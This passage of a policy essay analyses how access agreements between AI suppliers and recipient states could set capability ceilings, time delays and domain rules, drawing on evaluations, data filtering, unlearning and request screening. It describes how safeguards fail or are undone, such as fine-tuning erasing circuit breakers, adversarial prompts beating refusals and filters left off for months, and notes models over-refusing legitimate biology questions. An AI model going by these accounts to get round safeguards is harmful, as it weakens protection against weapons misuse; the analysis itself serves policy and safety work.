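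The annex should therefore set a minimum testing effort. It could specify how many attempts testers make, which tools the model gets, how long skilled people spend working with it, and whether it is tested with its safeguards off. If the supplier plans to hand over the weights, testers should also train the model further on dangerous material, since a recipient could do the same.

Even a careful test measures only what people can get the model to do at the time. Suppose a model tests below the ceiling in January and goes to the recipient, whose tax office and hospitals build services on it. In September, someone in another country publishes software that lets the model plan and check its own laboratory work, and the model exceeds the ceiling when it is retested. If the supplier then withdraws the model, the hospitals lose a system they depend on.

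Regular retesting makes such surprises less abrupt. Anthropic switched from evaluating its models every three months to every six because it found that short deadlines led to rushed elicitation. An agreement could adopt the longer interval and require the supplier to keep a withdrawn model running for essential services until it provides a replacement. It could also allow some risk from models already delivered, which would be easier to defend when the gain in ability is modest.

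### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Tests will often leave a model's danger uncertain. Suppose Annex A withholds any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success at a laboratory task. Hong and colleagues' best estimate is a factor of 1.4, but their interval extends to 2.62, so the models they tested could be on either side of the line. A clause that withholds a model unless tests show it is below the line would keep these models from the recipient, while a clause that supplies a model unless tests show it is above the line would let the recipient have them. A larger trial might show which side they are on, but under the first wording a supplier that would rather not share has no reason to pay for one.

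Companies have used the first, more cautious wording for their safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold, although it had not established that it was. An uplift trial of Opus 4 listed by Gupta and colleagues had found an uplift of 2.53 times. That summer, participants in the laboratory trial used several models, including some from the Opus 4 series, with no significant effect on how many finished. That trial was too small to prove the protections unnecessary.

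OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of evaluations, the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. OpenAI tightened security and paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new rules. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, so the caution was justified in this case.

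A mistaken safeguard blocks some questions from a company's customers, and the company can correct it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A mistaken ceiling denies the recipient the whole model, including its uses in accounting and road planning. The mistake is also harder to notice, because nobody in the country can use the model, so nobody complains about wrongly refused questions.

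A drafter could vary the burden of proof with the severity of the harm. For a weapon that might cause a pandemic, it seems reasonable to withhold a model until the supplier can rule out the danger. For attacks that would cause financial losses but few deaths, the supplier should probably have to show that the danger exists before withholding the model. In either case, the annex can require trials large enough to produce useful results.

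### Who decides, and who can move the line

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement about risk. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. If an access agreement copied these arrangements, the supplier's officers would decide whether the supplier had to keep its promise. A panel with members from both sides would be fairer, if it had a deadline. The clause should also specify what happens if the panel fails to agree, since otherwise whoever benefits from the status quo can stall. Outside checks on the test results need their own provisions.

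Company thresholds also change quickly. Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year. The May 2026 version revised the threshold for novel weapons, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records a new threshold for automated AI research. Frequent revision makes sense for a company that is still learning what its models can do. But if Annex A refers to "the Supplier's published policy", the supplier's board can change the terms of an international agreement at any time by revising that policy.

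The biggest change was to what happens when a company can't meet its own standard. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic first promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that the world might become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued.

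Competition thus gave Anthropic a reason to loosen a rule that would have burdened it. A ceiling in an access agreement mostly burdens the recipient, so the supplier would feel much less pressure to loosen it and might even want to tighten it. To counter this, the annex could fix the threshold on the date of signature. The supplier could then loosen it at any time, but could tighten it only with the recipient's consent or, in an emergency, for ninety days while the panel considers the evidence.

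### When every new model is over the line

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber and GPT-6 Astra as Critical. A ceiling at the High level would have withheld both, and a ceiling at the Critical level would have withheld only Astra. Anthropic sells Fable 5 with biology safeguards, and its policy commits it to keeping ASL-3 protections, so it appears to treat its leading model as at or near the lower weapons threshold. Reflection AI's Beam is an exception among prominent Western models of 2026. Reflection rated it "Limited" in biology, chemistry, cyber and loss of control, partly because that rating compares it with other open models.

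A developer's models can cross a capability ceiling within one or two releases. OpenAI's models scored 27 per cent on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The company said then that it was planning as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. Newer general-purpose models tend to be better at most things, including the dangerous ones, so a fixed ceiling can leave the recipient with the last model that stayed below it.

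Suppose a state signs in January 2026 with a ceiling at OpenAI's High level, and every later model is at least High. Under the twelve-month time delay, the state would receive Astra in September 2027. Under the ceiling, it would still be using a model from 2025 for translating laws and diagnosing patients, as well as for biology and hacking. It would fall further behind each year while keeping its promise not to build an alternative.

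The recipient would be worse off than an ordinary customer. OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed, and anyone with a suitable account could use it from September. The ceiling would have no effect unless the supplier also closed commercial accounts in the recipient's territory. The recipient would then have less access than a neighbour that had made no promises, despite having promised restraint in return for access.

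The parties could avoid much of this by applying the ceiling to the model as supplied, with its safeguards on. Astra is over the Critical threshold because of what OpenAI says it can do "with the right tools and access", but OpenAI judged that its safeguards made it fit for release. A recipient could ask for the model it receives to be judged in the same way.

Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's screening for biological weapons was missing from exchanges with its contractors for eleven months. An agreement that relied on those filters would have treated the model as safe throughout. Relying on safeguards also suits only models used over a network.

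Amazon's handling of radiological weapons risk suggests a better procedure. Gupta and colleagues report that after their study found material uplift, Amazon trained the model against the particular kinds of help involved, updated its content filters and ran the tests again. The revised model was below the thresholds. An access agreement could require the supplier to attempt similar fixes and deliver the repaired model within, say, six months. Without such a duty, the supplier could use a failed test as an excuse to withhold the model indefinitely.

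It may not be possible to remove the dangerous skill from some models, especially if that skill is hacking, which is close to ordinary programming. The recipient should then get other compensation, such as more computing time on an older model or defensive help from people who can use the withheld one. Neither would fully make up for losing access to the frontier model.

### A fixed line or one that moves

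The frozen recipient is mainly a problem for fixed thresholds. Anthropic's upper weapons threshold uses a fixed baseline, which is what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. As models improve, more of them will exceed that baseline, even if every attacker in the world can already download a model that gives the same help.

Reflection AI uses a relative threshold, under which its model Beam counts as Limited if it does not materially worsen existing threats compared with similar open-weight models. Beam's virology score was more than twice the experts', but two open models had scored higher. On the pathogen test Beam came first, with 61 per cent against 60.7 per cent for GLM-5.2. Each model had answered 100 questions three times, so the difference was one answer in 300. A relative ceiling needs some tolerance so that models are not withheld over differences this small.

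A relative threshold better shows what withholding a model would achieve, which most uplift trials don't measure. Hong and colleagues blocked all AI tools for their control group, and Gupta and colleagues gave theirs a traditional search engine. Both comparisons show how much AI helps a novice who otherwise has none, but an attacker in the recipient state could use an open-weight model. A trial for Annex A should give the control group the best open-weight model available, and would probably find less uplift.

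The first of two serious objections is that the least careful developer in the world would set the ceiling. If a company published a model that gave real help with biological weapons, the supplier would have to offer the recipient an equally dangerous model. Withholding that model would still do some good, because open models take hardware and skill to run, and governments might persuade hosting companies to remove the published model.

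Second, small increases add up. If the rule tolerates models that give 10 per cent more help than the best open one, and open developers repeatedly catch up, the permitted level more than doubles after eight rounds, though no single increase is large. Anthropic's policy places checks on this kind of reasoning. When the company justifies a decision largely by pointing to the risks from other developers' models, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must approve the decision, as well as its executives. The company must also say when a model's risks are high in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

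The sensible compromise is to combine the two kinds of threshold according to the harm. For weapons that could cause a pandemic, the fixed line could apply on its own, because one success might be enough and a late withdrawal would not undo it. For other harms, the supplier could withhold a model only if it exceeded both a fixed line and what was already available. A specimen annex for a model used over a network might read:

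> 1. The Supplier shall withhold a model that, with its safeguards in place, gives a small team material help in creating a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.
>
> 2. The Supplier shall withhold a model that, with its safeguards in place, gives a person without specialist training material help in any other attack listed in Schedule 1, but only if it gives materially more help than the best open-weight model.
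>
> 3. The Joint Panel shall decide within sixty days whether a model meets either condition, using the tests and minimum effort in Schedule 2. If the Panel has not decided on paragraph 1 by then, the Supplier shall withhold the model. If the Panel has found that the model does not meet paragraph 1 but has not decided on paragraph 2, the Supplier shall supply it.
>
> 4. The Supplier shall try to repair each withheld model, and the Joint Panel shall retest it every six months.

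Schedule 2 would need to define "material help" with a number. The panel's deadline is also tight, since the laboratory trial alone took eight weeks. For most models, the panel would have to rely on quicker tests and on trials that the supplier began before release.

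## Writing a fixed time delay

A time delay needs no annex of dangerous abilities and no panel to apply it, so the twelve-month specimen clause given earlier fits in one sentence. But that sentence leaves so much undefined that a supplier could obey it and still deliver very little. The parties also need to agree on what starts the twelve months, whether an updated model counts as the same model, and what happens if the supplier retires the model before the twelve months end.

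### When the clock starts

A fixed delay could run from the date a developer finishes training a model, the date its own staff start using it, or the date customers can first buy it. These dates may be months apart.

The recipient would get the model soonest if the delay were counted from the end of training, but training has no clear end. A developer first pre-trains a model on a large body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse certain requests. It may build several products from one pre-trained model. If a one-year delay runs from the end of pre-training, a new product built on a year-old model is due to the recipient on the day it is released, which few suppliers would accept. A supplier could put off the start of a delay that runs from the end of all training indefinitely by continuing to adjust the model. The recipient can't observe either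 date from outside.

First internal use is closer to when the supplier begins to benefit, but it can happen in stages. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model. If the delay began only at full deployment, a supplier could let half its engineers use a model for a year first.

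The date of public release is the easiest for the recipient to see, but a supplier can avoid releasing a model publicly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a delay counted from public release would never have begun. The specimen clause's "any outside customer" is a better trigger, though a supplier might describe such organisations as research partners rather than customers. A supplier can also postpone the start out of caution, without trying to evade the rule. The Straits Times also reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. A recipient whose delay ran from release would have to wait for the pause to end, then wait another twelve months.

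The safest course for the recipient is to name several events and count from whichever comes first.

### How long it runs, and for which version

The right number of months depends on the purpose of the delay, but the wording also matters. If the period is "twelve months, excluding any time spent on safety review", the supplier can keep extending the delay by opening reviews. The parties can prevent this by setting a maximum delay that no review can extend.

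Updates raise a similar problem. If every update restarts the delay, a model updated each quarter never becomes twelve months old. If updates never restart it, the supplier would have to share a large improvement to an old model before a full year had passed, so it would release the improved model under a new name. It is simpler to give the recipient each version a year after that version's release.

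But a year-old version also has year-old safeguards. The supplier should pass on repairs to safeguards immediately, but it may be hard to tell a repair from an improvement. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, it made the model more useful without making it more capable. A recipient would probably call that a repair and expect it immediately, while a supplier could call it a new version and start another one-year delay.

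The supplier can also deliver the right version on the right day in a form that is nearly useless. A model does much less without the right tools around it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, chooses and adjusts these tools for each model it tests, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Under the specimen clause, a supplier could leave out the tools, allow only a hundred requests a day and still charge the original price. By the delivery date, the recipient might be able to download an open-weight model of similar ability.

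### When the supplier retires the model first

Some models are withdrawn less than twelve months after release. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and removed it from its API that July, having introduced a much cheaper model that performed similarly. Under a twelve-month clause, the recipient would have become eligible for access in February 2026, seven months after other software developers lost it. The supplier might then say that it had no service left to provide.

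Storing a retired model's weights costs little, but running the model is expensive because chips have to hold it in memory even when hardly anyone is using it. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, and an access guarantee could add several models to that number. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a supplier that owed the recipient a year's use of each model would be running about five old models at once, perhaps with no other users to share the cost.

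Old safeguards also need upkeep. People keep finding new ways around a model's refusals, and the supplier has to adapt its filters to each version and test them. If it stops, the recipient's version may become the easiest to misuse. But if the agreement lets the supplier withhold any model with outdated safeguards, the supplier can escape its promise to deliver a model by neglecting that model's safeguards.

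A right of replacement would deal with most of this. The supplier could retire a model as long as it offered another that did at least as well on agreed tests. The replacement would often be less than a year old, so a supplier that objected to sharing it early could keep the old model running instead. A fuller clause might read:

> 1. The delay for each version of a model begins on the day anyone outside the Supplier first uses it for anything except safety testing, or ninety days after the Supplier's staff first use it for ordinary work, whichever is earlier.
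>
> 2. The Supplier shall supply each version twelve months after its delay begins, with the tools and usage limits that commercial customers had, and at a price no higher than it charges for current models of similar ability. No review or update shall extend this period.
>
> 3. The Supplier shall repair the safeguards on the Recipient's versions as soon as it repairs its own.
>
> 4. The Supplier shall keep each version available to the Recipient for twelve months, or replace it with a model that performs at least as well on the tests in Schedule 3.

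The parties will still argue about what counts as "ordinary work", and the clause would not cover a model that the supplier only tests. That exception seems tolerable, since the supplier would also get little use from the model.

### A fixed date and a moving gap

Even a well-drafted clause fixes only the date when the recipient gets a model. The recipient also needs to know how far behind it will be, which depends on how fast the supplier's models improve. If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months and the delay is *L* months, the supplier's newest model scores 2^(*L/d*) times as high as the one the recipient has just received.

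| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 2 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 10 | 64 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 | 102 | 4,096 |

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

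METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which *METR Time Horizons* converts to growth of about 3.3 times a year. Growth has since sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. By October 2026, METR's fit for models since 2023 was about 129 days, with a 95 per cent interval from 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. With a twelve-month delay, that interval alone means that frontier time horizons could be between 5 and 11 times as long as those of the models recipients can use.

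METR's latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks to the tests. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

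Under the specimen clause, a recipient would have received Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2026, a year after its release. That model's time horizon was about five hours. If the frontier time horizon was by then a working week of forty hours, the recipient's new model would have been behind by a factor of about eight. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

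A negotiator would have struggled to foresee this when Opus 4.5 came out. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra decided the forecast had been much too conservative.

The pace may be rising again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own index of test results, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The 95 per cent interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and variations in method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged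 overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

If progress is twice as fast, a 12-month delay leaves the recipient as far behind as a 24-month delay used to. In the formula, cutting the doubling time from four months to two raises the ratio from 8 to 64. With METR's factors of 1.3 and 3, the ratio would be about 15 and 512, respectively. These numbers are only illustrations, because Anthropic's index is not a time horizon and public models' time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November.

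Public models may understate the pace of progress, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that they could fit a pace that barely changed apart from one jump at Mythos, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. A recipient normally sees only the public models. If the supplier's staff use a model for three months before customers do, and a twelve-month delay runs from the first sale, the recipient is fifteen months behind the supplier. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that raises the ratio from 10 to 18.

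The parties could fix the gap and let the date move. To keep the ratio at four, the delay would have to last two doublings, which is fourteen months at the old pace, about seven at the current one and four if the doubling time fell to two months. But the recipient would no longer know when to expect a model, and both sides would have to trust the measure. METR doesn't test every model, and as of mid-2026 it warned on its page that results above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

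Counting releases would be easier. The clause could require delivery after twelve months or once the supplier has sold two models more capable than the withheld one, whichever comes first. The wait would shorten when releases came faster, but the supplier could avoid this by holding them back or making each one a bigger advance.

### What the rates leave out

Most of METR's time-horizon tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. METR warns that ordinary jobs are messier and depend on context that its tasks leave out. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, so the ratio might apply to a recipient's tax office or hospitals even though the number of hours would not.

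Data from real work suggest a slower pace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. A recipient whose work resembles those companies' research may lose less by waiting than the table suggests.

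Some tasks are still beyond every model. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A recipient with last year's model is no worse off on such tasks.

The same multiple also doesn't always mean the same step in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* goes further, arguing that benchmarks may show which of two models is better but not how many times better it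 is. On that view, a ratio of 8 or 64 has no direct meaning for a hospital, and the recipient should ask which of its own tasks the newest model can do that last year's can't.

METR's assessment of Anthropic also lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A recipient estimating its future lag would not have that evidence.

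### What the wait can reveal

A capability ceiling depends on what testers know when they judge a model. A delay also protects against dangers they missed, if those dangers are discovered before delivery.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered models that the company had in mid-July. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. If a ceiling had been set at that threshold and the parties had relied on the company's own assessment, the recipient could have received the models in the summer. Under a twelve-month delay that began in mid-July, the recipient would not have had the models by November, and the parties would have had eight months left to consider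 METR's doubts.

The time a problem takes to surface varies widely. The technique behind the June order against Fable 5 came to light within three days of the model's release, while the gap in Anthropic's screening of contractors' chats lasted eleven months. A six-month delay would have been long enough for the first problem to appear but not the second. Too few such cases exist to estimate how much safety each extra month adds.

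The discovery of faults also depends on how many people use the model during the delay. Millions of users will probably find more faults than a few hundred engineers would, and almost none will be found if nobody runs the model. This is a good safety argument for counting the delay from public release, despite the loopholes. The longer clause above protects the recipient by starting the delay earlier, but the supplier may then have to deliver a model that has had little public use. A drafter who cares most about missed hazards could require several months of public use before delivery, with an outer limit so that the supplier can't postpone release forever.

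A strict time delay obliges the supplier to deliver the model when the delay ends, no matter what people have learned about its dangers in the meantime. Suppose the delay is twelve months and, in the tenth month, researchers show that the model can guide a small team through making a pandemic virus. Two months later, the supplier must either break its promise or provide the model. It could at least add safeguards first if it supplies the model over a network, but not if it owes the weights.

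The obvious remedy is an exception for dangers discovered during the delay. This brings back part of the capability ceiling, along with its arguments about tests and thresholds. The exception could be narrower than a ceiling, because the supplier would have to cite a specific finding, not just say that it couldn't rule out a danger. It would also need a deadline for settling disputes, or a supplier reluctant to share might keep withholding the system by reporting a new danger shortly before each delay ends.

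### GPT-2 in 2019

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages to learn about the model's risks. GPT-2 could continue almost any passage of text, and the company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. When OpenAI announced the model in February, it published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August. The full model followed on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

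Outside researchers studied the risks in the meantime. OpenAI reported in November that people in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

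The stages produced useful information, and the small difference in credibility was a fair reason to expect little extra harm from the last stage. But OpenAI had not promised anyone a date, so it could have stopped after August if the findings had been worse. A supplier under a strict time delay cannot do that. Withholding the full model also achieved less after two recent Brown University graduates published their own version of the same size that August. GPT-2 was also an easy test, because it could do far less for a criminal than current models can.

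### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a delay in AI companies' own use of their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. Amodei rejects a general pause and instead proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. This wait is meant to slow the supplier down. It would not postpone what a foreign customer receives, as a delay in an access guarantee does, so a company could observe it and still sell the model abroad on the first day.

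Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay as an experiment. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The delay runs from the end of training and covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström finds it hopelessly short, because the waits would total only twelve weeks even over six more generations of Claude, a number he considers optimistic.

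*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a published model of AI progress to estimate how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). By this estimate, a 60-day wait would postpone ASI by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The delay formula also suggests that a short wait has a small effect. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an AI model sixty days behind the newest trails it by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 10 for one a year behind.

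If such a wait did slow the supplier, the recipient's twelve-month delay would leave a smaller gap between them. The wait could also postpone delivery if the recipient's delay starts only when the supplier may use a new model for every purpose. The recipient should therefore insist that the two periods run at the same time.

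## Writing separate rules for health, biology and cyber

A domain rule is meant to let a recipient's hospitals use a model without waiting out a time delay. The specimen clause listed permitted health uses in one annex and forbidden cyber operations in another. Such lists are easy to write, but one set of weights holds all of a model's abilities, so the supplier also needs a technical or administrative way to provide some and refuse others.

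### From uses to skills

A drafter can begin with the tasks the recipient wants done. "Health" is too broad, since it includes booking appointments, reading scans, tracing outbreaks and developing vaccines. For each task, the drafter asks whether the skill it takes would also help someone cause a harm the supplier fears. If the overlap is small, the supplier can provide the model for that task on the day of release. If it is large, the parties have to choose a means of separation and then test it. For a national health service, a first draft might look like this:

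| Task | Skill shared with a feared harm | Starting rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translating letters, booking appointments | Almost none | Supply on release |
| Diagnosing patients, checking prescriptions | Some toxicology | Supply on release, with screening |
| Tracing an outbreak | Virology and genomics | Screening for most users, fuller access for public-health laboratories |
| Designing a protein drug | Predicting how a changed protein or virus behaves | Verified laboratories only |
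| Finding and fixing flaws in hospital software | Finding flaws | Supply on release, with screening |
| Testing whether someone can break in | Building working attacks | Verified security teams only |

Most of a hospital's daily requests would presumably fall in the first two rows. The last two rows are cyber work that a health service needs. If Annex C withholds cyber operations from the whole country, the hospital can use the model to diagnose patients but not to check the network that stores their records.

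Testing a separation means counting two errors, harmful help that gets through and legitimate help that the safeguards block. Suppose the health service sends a million legitimate requests a month, and ten harmful ones arrive among them. A screen that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the legitimate requests will stop 10,000 of those and still let one harmful request through. A stricter setting would catch more of the harmful requests but also obstruct more doctors. That may be worth it if the harmful requests concern a pandemic virus, but probably isn't if they concern stolen passwords. The annex should therefore set limits on both errors separately for each harm.

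### Leaving hazardous text out of training

A model picks up most of its knowledge from the text used in pre-training. A developer can try removing the dangerous part of that text before training, so that it is harder to get dangerous information from the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. They first searched every document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and kept the more than 90 per cent that contained fewer than two. In the main phase of training, they removed the rest, 8.4 per cent of documents. In the final phase, one version of the filter used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless, which cut the share removed from 9.4 to 5 per cent. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power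 as training.

On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology, and they lost nothing measurable in unrelated subjects. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the models still substantially resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words), over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

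O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless ability on school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. This omission matters for a health rule. An infectious-disease hospital needs both omitted subjects, and we can't tell from this experiment how much such a hospital would lose.

Anthropic's researchers found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score each document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a cut-off. The filtered model answered 30.8 per cent of hazardous questions correctly, against 33.7 per cent for an unfiltered one. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filtered model lost a third of its margin over guessing:

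(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

It showed no significant loss on ordinary tests. Setting the cut-off more aggressively mainly cost the model harmless chemistry and biology.

The filter that best sorted artificial examples was a classifier built on a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model's hazardous score rose slightly. An annex should therefore set requirements for the finished model, because a filter that does well in tests may not make the model safer.

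Drafters should be careful with the test, too. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent on the standard set of hazardous biology questions. They discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

A more recent method removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, researchers from Anthropic and Stanford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The filter reduced a 1.8-billion-parameter model's medical ability as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 7,000, while the model kept its ability in related fields. An access agreement would call for the opposite, keeping medical ability and removing ability in a related field. Still, it's encouraging that filtering can separate such closely related subjects, at least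 in a small model.

One limit of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a supplier offering the model over a network could benefit from this by letting only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material. The supplier could then give a virology institute the full service and a tax office only the filtered model.

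The other limit is that these models were tiny by 2026 standards, and a model that reasons better may work out some of what its training left out. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance* worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. He writes that aggressive filtering might work for a time but won't hold up as models improve.

The supplier must also choose what to filter before training begins. It would probably train one filtered model for all its customers and decide afterwards who may use the database, because training a separate frontier model for each recipient's annex is unlikely to be practical.

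Filtering training data would do little to limit a model's hacking ability. A developer can leave out a virology paper without making a model worse at accounting, but a programmer has to recognise insecure code to write secure code, and examples of both appear throughout the text from which models learn to program.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning means trying to remove knowledge from a finished model. It would suit an access agreement better than filtering would, because the supplier could take its existing model and remove whatever the annex listed.

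O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one such method, circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the model that disrupt its internal processing of harmful material and leave the rest alone. Before anyone tampered with the models, the two approaches did about equally well. Circuit breaking also made it harder for the model to use a hazardous passage supplied in its prompt, which filtering failed to do.

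It was much less durable. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly made it ineffective but did not affect the filtered models. A hospital that received the weights of a model with this safeguard and trained it further on its own medical notes might remove the safeguard by accident. Using both methods together gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

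Chen and colleagues similarly judge that, in general, people can often recover the knowledge unlearning was meant to remove, or else the process damages useful abilities. A supplier that keeps the weights can prevent further training, so it could still use unlearning as one of several safeguards.

### Screening requests and answers

Commercial services mostly separate health, biology and cyber while the model is in use, through its trained refusals and the classifiers on the supplier's servers. The supplier can correct the classifiers in an afternoon and set them differently for different users, so a hospital and a research institute could use the same model under different rules.

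When OpenAI tested its models with attempts to trick them into giving forbidden cyber help, the refusal rate improved from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These rates count only the models' own refusals, before classifiers are applied.

One layer of a model's safeguards can fail while the whole system looks sound. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested versions of the model with different safeguards switched off. An early version with its classifiers disabled rarely refused requests for help evading DNA sellers' safety screening, but every version with the full set of safeguards did refuse. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI provided an updated version that refused all the requests even without the classifiers. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

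The classifiers covered that gap for ordinary customers, but a state that received the weights would have been exposed to it, because the classifiers run on the supplier's machines and aren't included with the weights. An agreement should require separate tests of each layer, especially if the supplier might later hand over the weights.

Screening can also block much legitimate work. SecureBio reports that two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions in its tests of human pathology and molecular biology. On the questions they answered, they scored higher than the newer model under test. SecureBio designs its tests around misuse, so a doctor's everyday questions would presumably be refused less often. But a hospital laboratory facing an unfamiliar infection may need to ask something similar to a test question, when a refusal would do the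 most harm.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for biology researchers with beneficial aims. Many security staff have also met high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

The language of a request may also matter for a recipient. O'Brien and colleagues list multilingual web text and cultural bias in content moderation among the known difficulties of filtering data. A screen tuned mostly on English might block harmless questions in Amharic, or miss harmful ones. The recipient's own doctors and engineers should therefore write some of the legitimate requests that the parties use for testing.

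### Protein design

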